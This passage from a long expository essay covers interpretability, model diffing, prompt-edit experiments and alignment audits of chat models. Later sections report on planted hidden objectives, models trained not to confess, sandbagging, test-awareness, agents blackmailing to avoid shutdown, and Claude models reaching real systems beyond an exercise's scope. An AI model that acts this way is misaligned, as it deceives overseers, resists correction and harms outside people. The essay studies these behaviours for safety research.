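A comparison can also reveal what a default lacks. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on both models and listed the 20 features whose average activity had changed most. Eight had become less active, and none of these was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so someone who examined only that model would probably have overlooked them.

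However, changing the model doesn't always account for the starting value that feature attribution leaves unexplained. The researchers also ran integrated gradients on both models and subtracted the scores, which showed that the word "mild" had gained the most influence. But each model's scores add up to its output minus its own starting value. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of recommending urgent care from 60% to 40% for one prompt, and from 30% to 15% for the blank reference input. The scores then sum to 30 points before fine-tuning and 25 after, so subtracting them accounts for only 5 points of the 20-point fall and leaves out the 15 points that come from the change in starting value.

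The experiment also takes the original 29% as given. A doctor might worry more that the original model failed to recommend urgent care in 71% of emergencies, although the keyword search behind these figures may have missed some recommendations. Explaining that failure would require a different reference.

### Features that only the chat model has

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and its base model. Each feature has a single level of activity but a separate direction in each model:

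base activation ≈ base bias + sum of (feature activity × base direction)

chat activation ≈ chat bias + sum of (feature activity × chat direction)

If a feature's base direction has a length of zero, the feature seems to belong to the chat model alone. The original version of the method greatly overstated the number of such features. Its training penalized long directions, which could shrink a base direction to zero even when the base model used the concept. Minder and colleagues switched to a rule that keeps only the most active features, and most of the chat-only features it found passed their tests. But in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a feature may look new only because fine-tuning rotated its direction.

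To test how much of the chat model's behavior the crosscoder captured, the researchers inserted the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model, which changed its predictions. They then replaced the part of those activations that the crosscoder represents with the chat model's version. This removed 59% of the change in predictions over whole responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start.

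About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. But most of the features the researchers describe respond to specific triggers, such as a harmful request, a false claim, a question about the model's feelings or a request for a reply of a certain length. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a constant change could end up in the bias terms instead of a feature. The replacement experiment used the chat model's bias, so the 59% and 78% don't measure how much of the default is in those terms.

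Researchers have also looked for such a constant directly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's activations before fine-tuning from those after it, and averaged the result over the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts. They did this for 33 models that had been narrowly fine-tuned, for example on false facts about baking cakes. An AI agent that could see the results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them.

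However, broad fine-tuning like that behind chat models left few or no detectable traces. The researchers suspect that training on a single subject causes the traces, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow data removed most of them. The choice of web text may also matter, because a habit tied to the conversation format, like the hidden goal that Lindsey and colleagues studied, would hardly show up on a web page.

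### A constant that produces an assistant

The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* gives more direct evidence that a constant can turn a base model into something like an assistant. A researcher froze the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base and used example conversations to train steering vectors for each of its 36 layers. The model added the same vectors for every prompt. The best runs used three vectors per layer, or 276,000 trainable numbers in a model with about 4 billion weights.

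Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the steered model on 25 tasks for following instructions, helpfulness, coherence and ending its turn properly. The best runs came close to Qwen's official chat version, and the steered model consistently called itself an AI assistant. It mainly struggled to end its turn, and one of the better runs typically managed six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's lines as well. The evaluation was simple, and its scores did not always match the researcher's own impression of which run was better.

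Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, one constant vector per layer raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a fine-tuning method with roughly a hundred times as many trainable numbers, reached 74.5%. They also split LoRA's effect into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. For traits such as a persona, a language or a format, the constant part alone kept 88% of the improvement, while removing it left 33%.

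These results support changing the reference. The added vector itself cancels when we compare two prompts, but it is the whole difference between the steered model and the base model, so comparing the models would reveal it immediately.

The difference between the base model and the assistant may explain little of what the assistant does. The vectors are the same for every input, and as Gröger and colleagues point out, all variation in how the model responds to different inputs comes from the frozen base model. The vectors explain why the model writes as an assistant rather than as a base model would, but explaining how it writes a bread recipe for one user and a poem for another requires explaining the base model.

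The Qwen experiment also does not show what official chat training does. The vectors were small compared with the models' activations, which the researcher takes as a sign that ordinary training uses a very different mechanism. The base model may also have needed little help to complete conversations, since it still did so when the researcher reversed the vectors' signs, although it became much worse at ending its turns. When Lu and colleagues steered base models along the Assistant Axis, the results likewise suggested that much of the assistant's character was available before chat training.

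### Comparing two developers' models

Comparing chat models from different developers can expose defaults that a model shares with its developer's earlier models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B using a crosscoder with some features reserved for each model. They found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful answer when they steered against the Party-alignment feature.

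In a second comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they boosted the feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find leads that need checking, because most of the features reserved for one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behavior. Some of the interesting ones also appeared in only some training runs. The method is also not designed to explain what the two models have in common. If Llama and Qwen both give bread recipes in the same helpful tone, and represent that tone in similar ways, the tone will be among the shared features.

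### "Same as Alice"

A difference from a reference fully explains a model only to someone who already understands the reference. Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, makes this precise. An agent's policy π specifies which action it takes in each state S. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, define a complete explanation as a readable function that gives π(S) for every state. A contrastive explanation refers to a second policy that the user knows:

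- if the two policies choose different actions in S, it gives π(S)
- otherwise, it gives "same as contrast".

A reader who knows the second policy can work out the agent's every action from this explanation, but other readers learn only where the two policies differ.

Narayanan and colleagues tested which kind of explanation is easier to use. Participants saw a 20 × 20 maze and a decision tree that described an agent's policy, and had to predict the agent's next move. In the contrastive explanations, some branches of the tree ended in "same as Alice", so participants first memorized the policy of a player called Alice, who moves up if her vertical position is below 10, otherwise moves down, and stays put if something is in the way. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones had nine or ten, and each participant saw all four combinations of sizes.

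The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing practice questions. Among the rest, contrastive explanations were never significantly better, even when the contrastive tree was the smaller one. People answered faster with complete explanations whenever the contrastive tree was large, and rated complete explanations as easier whenever those were small. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. The effort of keeping Alice's policy in mind may explain why contrastive explanations didn't help. Participants probably hadn't forgotten the policy, because 98% recalled it correctly when asked.

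These were small puzzles, and the researchers think contrastive explanations may do better when a complete explanation is too large to understand, as it would be for a chat model. But nobody can memorize a base model's policy as the participants memorized Alice's. If we explain the bread recipe's grammar, facts about yeast and order of steps as "same as the base model", we still have to explain how the base model produces them.

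However, we may not need to explain a whole policy. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai et al., 2026) proposes explaining a behavior, defined as any function m that assigns a number to a policy. For example, if a music recommender plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of requests, that rate calls for an explanation even though no single choice of the song does. Similarly, the average length of a model's replies is a default that we can measure and ask about, though one 400-word bread recipe may be unremarkable. *BXRL* describes how to adapt three existing methods to explain why m is high, including one that traces it to training data, but does not implement them. Calling m high also implies a comparison with something.

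### A reference that is already safe

Safety checks place a further demand on the reference. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, search for the input on which a model f differs most from a reference model f₀:

maximum deviation = the largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) for any x in C

Here D measures the difference between two outputs, and C contains every input the model could receive, however unlikely. The reference must be a model that people already regard as safe, such as a medical risk score that doctors have used for decades or a device that a regulator has approved.

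Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than as a danger in itself, since the new model may have learned something useful. A small deviation is reassuring only if people are right to trust the reference model. For example, if an approved chat model flatters its users and its successor flatters them in exactly the same way, the maximum deviation is zero. A base model would be a poor reference because few people would vouch for its behavior. Wei and colleagues can compute the maximum deviation exactly and quickly for decision trees, but they leave methods designed for neural networks to future work.

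### Adding up the checkpoints

One reference needs neither an explanation nor a safety record. Before training, a network's weights are random and it outputs nonsense, so every habit of the finished model is a difference from that starting point. We can divide the whole difference into steps between successive checkpoints:

B(M_T) − B(M₀) = [B(M₁) − B(M₀)] + [B(M₂) − B(M₁)] + … + [B(M_T) − B(M_T₋₁)]

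The differences between successive stages of training add up to the whole change, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Fluent English cancels out when we compare a chat model with its base model, since both have it, but it appears when we compare an early stage of pretraining with a later one. So comparisons can, in principle, cover everything that training put into the default. Only what never changes, such as the network's architecture, cancels out at every step.

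This approach has helped with at least one general ability. Language models predict text better when they can use more of what came before, and researchers measure this by comparing a model's errors at the 500th token with its errors at the 50th. Barez and colleagues describe how this ability appears abruptly, in the same narrow window of training in which induction heads form. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads cause the improvement, but it gave researchers a candidate mechanism for an ability that models use on nearly any long text.

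Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can hide a large change. Suppose a habit grows from 0% to 80% of a model's replies over 20 steps, by 4 points each time. If researchers count only changes of at least 10 points as shifts, they will find no shift to explain. They can avoid this by also comparing checkpoints that are further apart, but those differ in more ways.

A more serious problem is that explanations of the changes in a measurement may not add up, even though the changes do. Barez and colleagues report that a model can keep a capability while different components take over producing it. Behavior doesn't change during that step, but an explanation of how the capability first arose may no longer describe how the finished model produces it. Features also drift during training, so a sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works less well on another. The effect of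 each step depends on the earlier ones. The constant vectors turned Qwen's base model into an assistant, but they would not have done so to an untrained network.

Often the checkpoints are not available. Some developers of public models, such as Pythia, have released versions saved throughout training, but for other models outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to disclose. If a model is available only through a company's service, researchers may have to compare outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model describe the differences between two models' responses. This worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and typically found more abstract differences. Such a comparison could show that one model writes longer recipes than another, but we would need access to the models' internals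 to find out how either one determines the length.

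## Prompt-editing experiments and behavior that no edit moves

Researchers can also test an explanation without looking inside the model, by editing the prompt and checking whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation predicts. This test is less informative when the model does the same thing after every edit.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Suppose someone asks a chat model whether eagles can fly, and it says yes, explaining that all birds can fly. We would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. A good explanation lets people correctly predict the model's answers to related inputs. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this property counterfactual simulatability.

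An explanation can sound sensible and still fail this test. GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered "no". Chen and colleagues found that predictions based on such explanations were right only about 80% of the time when there were two possible answers. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to better predictions.

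People might also have predicted the answers correctly without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have a second model predict the answers twice, first without the explanation and then with it:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. For 18 models that explained their own answers, the average gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

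Explaining a default earns no credit on this measure. Suppose a chat model replies politely to every version of a request. Anyone familiar with chat models would predict this without an explanation, so accuracy is 100% with or without one, and the gain is 0/0 even if the explanation fully accounts for how the network produces politeness.

A similar problem arises when edits rarely change a model's answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, point out that if only 5% of edits change the answer, someone who always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time. They therefore measure how much a prediction improves on this kind of simple rule. The correction is fair, but even a true explanation can then improve accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

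### The CHIVE pipeline

Many tests of explanations plant a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, so the researchers know in advance what might influence the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead look for causes that nobody knew beforehand. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
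2. **Screen.** An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behavior is on a scale from 1 to 5. It keeps behaviors that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of responses.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects another 30 responses each time, and compares how often the behavior occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge model rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

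In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain some animation code that included this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

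| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "max" and "min", with a comment explaining what they do | 73% |
| "max" and "min", without the surrounding code | 93% |

The investigator concluded that Gemma relied on names that suggest a range instead of following the arithmetic. The result in the last row ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. An edit that doesn't change the model's behavior can therefore help explain it, if another edit does change it.

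### How defaults drop out

In CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues exclude conversations of fewer than 400 characters because very short prompts tend to produce simple, generic behavior that leaves little to explain. This makes sense for finding strange mistakes, but we would expect a model's defaults to appear in generic behavior. A request for a bread recipe would have little chance of being included. A longer request could pass the length filter, but the investigator would also have to find the reply unexpected.

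More is lost when Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into test questions. They count an edit as changing the behavior if its rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the rate moves by at most 15, and they leave out anything in between. Suppose a model ends all 30 of its replies with an offer of further help. If it still does so in 26 of 30 replies after an edit, the rate has fallen by about 13 points, which counts as no effect. If every edit turns out this way, we learn several things that don't produce the offer, but not what does.

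Karvonen and colleagues also filter out edits that change several things at once, because it would be unclear which change mattered. But several parts of a network can each sustain the same habit, and if several parts of a prompt can too, only an edit that removes all of those parts will stop it.

CHIVE did identify some defaults. When asked to convert a user's code to MATLAB, one model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The investigator found sine waves with other MATLAB prompts too, but never when it asked for R or JavaScript. It concluded that the model strongly defaults to plotting sine waves in MATLAB.

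In another case, a user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model instead described the peace-seeking Wilson of real history. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, it described a peace-seeking leader in only 3 of 30. The model apparently relies on what it learned about Wilson even when a user tells it not to.

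Both defaults were surprising because they conflicted with the user's request. If the user had asked only for an example of a MATLAB plot, a sine wave would have been unremarkable. Both also disappeared after a suitable substitution in the prompt. Plotting a sine wave is a default among MATLAB prompts, but it is a deviation triggered by "MATLAB" among prompts for different programming languages. The edits don't explain why the model associates MATLAB with sine waves. Explaining that may require looking at its training data.

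Finding a substitution that would remove a chat model's helpful tone is harder, because the tone is the same for recipes, poems and code. One option is to remove the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. This would usually have switched off the features for the hidden goal that Lindsey and colleagues studied, but rewording a request would not have.

### What 30 out of 30 shows

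Suppose the offer of further help appears in all 30 replies after an edit. The model might still leave it out occasionally. If it does so with probability p, independently each time, the chance of seeing no exceptions in 30 replies is (1 − p)³⁰. To find the largest p that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The offer could therefore be missing from up to about 9.5% of replies. That exception rate hardly matters for an offer of help, but it would be alarming for a refusal to explain how to culture anthrax. To lower the upper limit to 1%, we would need 299 replies without an exception.

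Collecting more replies to the same prompts doesn't tell us about untried edits. If an investigator drew 15 edits at random from all possible edits and none had any effect, the same formula would put the share of possible edits that matter at no more than about 18%. But investigators choose edits they consider promising, which makes the evidence stronger if their instincts are good and weaker if they overlook the same kind of cause every time.

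Even if the figure were 18%, there could still be many triggers. The company's filter would block every message that contained a card number, but very few random edits to an allowed message would add one.

A behavior can also occur in every response without being a default. An investigator asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 television shows and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its written reasoning it explained the choice partly by the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the beginning of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. If the investigator had edited only the instructions for the story, the choice might have looked like a fixed preference.

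When no edit changes the behavior, we can infer that it doesn't depend strongly on any single tested feature. It might depend on an untested feature, on several features that can replace one another, or on something that every version of the prompt has in common. It might also come from training and not depend on anything in particular in the prompt. Editing more of the prompt can help distinguish the first three possibilities. To investigate the last, we can compare the model with its base model or an earlier checkpoint.

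### Do interpretability tools predict which edits matter?

We might need fewer edits if a tool could reveal what a model is relying on. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations. One was a sparse autoencoder with a short label for each feature. The others were a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words, and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. All three had been useful in auditing games, where researchers plant a behavior in a model and auditors try to find it.

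A predictor model read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behavior. It could use one of the tools up to five times. Each score below is the probability that the predictor rated an edit that changed the behavior above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
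|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Changing the settings and instructions for the tools made no difference.

The tools usually described both the behavior and the feature that the edit would change, but rarely connected the two. Both were already visible in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 edits that had changed Gemma's behavior, and the natural-language autoencoder explicitly identified the cause for only three (0.6%).

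The tools also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% for edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% for edits that did. On a test containing only defaults that no edit changes, the tool would therefore have seemed useful just because it made Opus more likely to answer "no effect".

Sometimes the tool helped for a better reason. Gemma recommended MiniLM as the best small model for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot had to respond in natural language. The tool's descriptions of Gemma's activations contained no sign of a distinction between models that can generate text and those that can't, so the predictor correctly inferred that the edit would make no difference. The distinction's absence from the descriptions also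 suggests why the edit failed.

Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only "suggestive evidence", though they don't conclude that the tools are worthless. They tested only tools that read activations, since steering or patching would come close to running the experiment itself. Most of the behaviors were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and anyone who can query the model can check what causes them. But developers often use these tools for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. In a summary of the work, they say that the failure on simple cases is not encouraging for harder ones.

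### Training models to predict their own behavior

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. After a model gave a response, they described an edit to the prompt and asked whether it would change the behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and a much larger Qwen model on about 40,000. On new investigations, both did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations.

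The training carried over to planted cues, which the researchers had not targeted. In one test, users gave their own opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, and Qwen3-8B agreed with them. Before training, the model always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and 9% of the cases where it would not. However, training the models to write full explanations gave mixed results. The explanations were often confident, specific and wrong, and they misled the strongest predictors.

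Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, had found the opposite bias in the same untrained model. The model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, but the answer changed in about half. Together, the two results suggest that the untrained model's predictions depend more on how researchers ask the question than on what the model would actually do.

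After training, Li and colleagues' Qwen model correctly predicted what would happen to its own answer 83.4% of the time. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen was correct 58.1% of the time. This suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that other models lack. But Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage using the same two models and more varied questions, and Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage.

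Success with planted hints may also overstate how well a method works in general. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would help a second model predict their answers. The training improved the predictions by 35 points when prompts contained hints, but by only 2 points for more general changes to a question.

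Training a model to describe its behavior can also change that behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) limited this by penalizing Qwen3-8B for departing from its original responses, but its behavior still changed somewhat. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behavior 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task, even though it had been trained only on explanations of the old behavior.

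All of these methods train a model to predict or explain individual responses. A default is a tendency across many conversations, and models seem poor at describing such tendencies in themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions barely correlated with the rates measured in different situations (r = 0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions about AI agents in general correlated with the measured rates just as well (0.28).

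A correlation measures how well a model predicts in which situations it is more likely to do something. It can't be calculated for a behavior that is equally common in every situation, and Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases in which the rate hardly varied. They did find a bias in the overall level of the predictions, with models predicting harmful behavior about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for a generic agent. A developer who asks a model about its defaults may therefore get a flattering description of AI assistants in general.

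Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The training improved only the kinds of prediction the models had practiced, and it changed their behavior. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to report a property of one response because the network represents that property while producing the response. But the rate of a behavior across many situations exists only in the weights as a whole, and no single run of the network represents it.

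If that is right, a chat model might learn to predict that a request for brevity would shorten its bread recipe, but it would have no internal record of how long its replies usually are. Giving a model its measured rates from other situations helped it predict its own behavior somewhat (r = 0.19), but a different model given the same record predicted that behavior better (r = 0.28).

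## What alignment audits find and what they can miss

Models are poor at describing their own tendencies, so developers rely on alignment audits, in which a person or an AI agent looks for hidden or unintended tendencies in a model. The auditor puts the model in a range of situations, reads its replies and follows up on anything suspicious, sometimes with tools that read or steer activations. A judge, often another language model, then scores the transcripts. The auditor can't call a reply suspicious without some idea of what an ordinary one looks like, so every audit has a reference, even if nobody writes it down.

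### Testing auditors on planted behaviors

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be fine or the audit may be weak. Researchers therefore test auditors in auditing games, using models with planted behaviors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Three of four human teams discovered the model's hidden objective, to exploit flaws in reward models. The always-active flaw features that Lindsey and colleagues traced reflected a similar goal. A team can play such a game only once, because its members then know the answer.

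Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor so they could repeat the game many times. They also trained 56 versions of the chat model Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some of these behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in many replies. Others appear only in special circumstances, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

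To plant each behavior, the researchers trained some models on example conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained all the models further to stop them from confessing, using either a milder method that showed the model only good answers or a stricter one that also penalized confessions.

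The agent could always chat with the model and change the model's instructions. In most configurations it had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it listed ten guesses about the planted behavior, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times per configuration.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (plain chat) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
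| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to start its reply with chosen words. "Scaffolded" means a second language model writes many varied inputs for the tool. Without scaffolding, the same three tools did no better than plain chat, partly because the agent barely used them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

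The 58.0% is an average of very different results. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models that had learned their behavior from documents, which leaves an average of about 31% for models that had learned it from conversations. The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from conversations and also had the stricter training. For them, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best represents how hard future models will be to audit.

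Two of the tools did worse than plain chat, and both draw attention to departures from a model's default behavior. One of them, honesty steering, adds a vector computed from pairs of honest and dishonest responses and shows the agent the model's replies with and without it. The steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have. The agent noticed the difference and spent its time on false leads.

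Petri is an open-source auditing agent that expands short instructions into long test conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with 106 instructions and kept the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores for being concerning and bizarre. Summaries of these transcripts helped an investigating agent identify deference to mistaken users, which it did in 41 of 64 investigations with the summaries and 17 without. But the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations without the summaries and only 37 with them. Selecting bizarre conversations is likely to discard ordinary ones, where we would expect to see defaults. However, the agent also questioned the model only about a third as often after reading the summaries, which may explain more of the drop.

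### A default can be easy to find

Sheshadri and colleagues checked that the training had worked by measuring how often the original Llama showed each behavior. Every trained model showed its planted behavior more strongly than the original did. This check is sensible, but it means every behavior in the benchmark is a deviation from a known model. If the original Llama had flattered users in every reply, flattery could not have passed the check, however much the model was trained.

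Success on planted behaviors may not carry over to traits that a model has always had. The researchers note that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerged more diffusely, because narrow training leaves readable traces. They also left Llama's existing quirks in place, but the benchmark counts only the planted behavior as a right answer, so an agent that correctly reported an existing quirk would get no credit.

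The agent did find some defaults, which is evidence against this pessimism. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond emotionally with the user appeared in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably identified them just by chatting. None of its tools compared the model with the original Llama, so it had to recognize these habits from its own idea of how an assistant should behave. It could presumably have recognized them just as well if Llama had always had them.

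A default can be easy to observe and still be hard to explain. The benchmark requires an auditor only to identify the behavior, so an auditor who reports that a model flatters everyone has succeeded. The auditor doesn't have to explain which internal computation produces the flattery or what might stop it. Sheshadri and colleagues know where the flattery came from because they put it there, but a developer who found the same habit in an ordinary chat model would still have to work that out.

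### Habits that the judge shares

Comparing a model with its predecessor can't reveal flattery that both share, and the flattery is even harder to notice if the judge has the same tendency. Suppose a chat model praises 90% of users' essay drafts, its predecessor praised 88%, and the judge is a third model from the same developer that would have praised the same drafts. The judge is then unlikely to flag the praise as excessive.

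Developers do use models to help audit related models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts of Claude models, and the company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of its risk assessment. Neither example shows that a reviewing model has missed a habit it shares with the models being audited.

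A judge from another developer might not be fully independent either. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall that models from across the industry misbehaved in similar ways in the previous year's experiments, for example by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. This is only weak evidence about defaults, because the blackmail was a response to an unusual scenario and the researchers easily recognized it.

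A judge can still detect a habit it shares with the model it is judging. For example, a model that praises everything can correctly identify whether a particular reply contains praise. The judge is more likely to miss the habit when the question is open, such as whether anything in a transcript is concerning. Researchers could measure the effect by planting the same habit in both the model and the judge, then checking whether the judge reports it less often. AuditBench can't settle this because its investigator is a Claude model and its targets are versions of Llama.

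### Omissions and values that seem normal

An auditor can notice an omission when it is selective, even though the missing information never appears in the transcript. In AuditBench, the concern for animal welfare is partly an omission, since the model withholds information from users who might harm animals. The agent found this concern in 60 of 64 investigations with plain chat. An auditor can compare the model's answers if, for example, it explains how to repair a fence but becomes evasive about trapping a fox.

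When a model omits something consistently, the auditor has no such contrast. Suppose a medical chatbot never mentions what a drug costs. Each answer may be accurate and complete by the auditor's standards, and only someone who already thought the chatbot should mention cost would notice the omission. As with the message filter, the auditor needs a list of what could have been included.

Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, is a similar problem because the auditor sees a mediocre answer but not the better one the model could have given. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in which the models' inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify the ones that sandbagged. Anthropic's risk report makes a separate argument about sandbagging spread thinly over many tasks.

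An audit can also miss a value because the auditor sees it and approves of it. One of AuditBench's planted behaviors is skepticism about laws that regulate AI. In models that had learned it from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the agent found it in only 1 of 16 investigations with plain chat. A doubtful answer about one bill can look like balanced analysis. With a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent found the behavior in 8 of 16. It probed the model's views on policy until it was clear that the model was skeptical about regulating AI in particular. If the model had been equally skeptical about all regulation, AI would not have stood out, and an auditor with the same politics might have considered the answers sensible.

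Auditors can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Lynch and colleagues list coaching whistleblowers among the alignment failures they found, along with sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Some people would consider helping a whistleblower admirable, at least in some cases. If everyone on an audit team felt that way, a model that did this by default might receive a good report.

### The assumption of being tested

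A model might behave well because it assumes someone is testing it. Auditors can compare its behavior with and without this assumption, unless the model makes the assumption in every audit.

Auditors can't tell from the audit alone whether a model that assumes it is being tested also assumes this in real use. If it does so in every real conversation, its behavior in the audit is a fair sample of its behavior in use, although the auditors may misunderstand the reason for it. The good behavior might end if a later version of the model learned to tell tests from real use. But if the assumption already disappears in some real situations, the audit is misleading now, because what looks like the model's default is a response to being audited.

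Assuming that an environment is simulated can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's assessment of the cybersecurity incidents describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems while working on security exercises. Their instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Because the models had been told they were in a simulation, the cases don't show that Claude assumes this by default, but they do show why such an assumption would be dangerous.

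In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behavior in the test, so counting good and bad runs can't show which is correct.

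### What system cards and outside reviews establish

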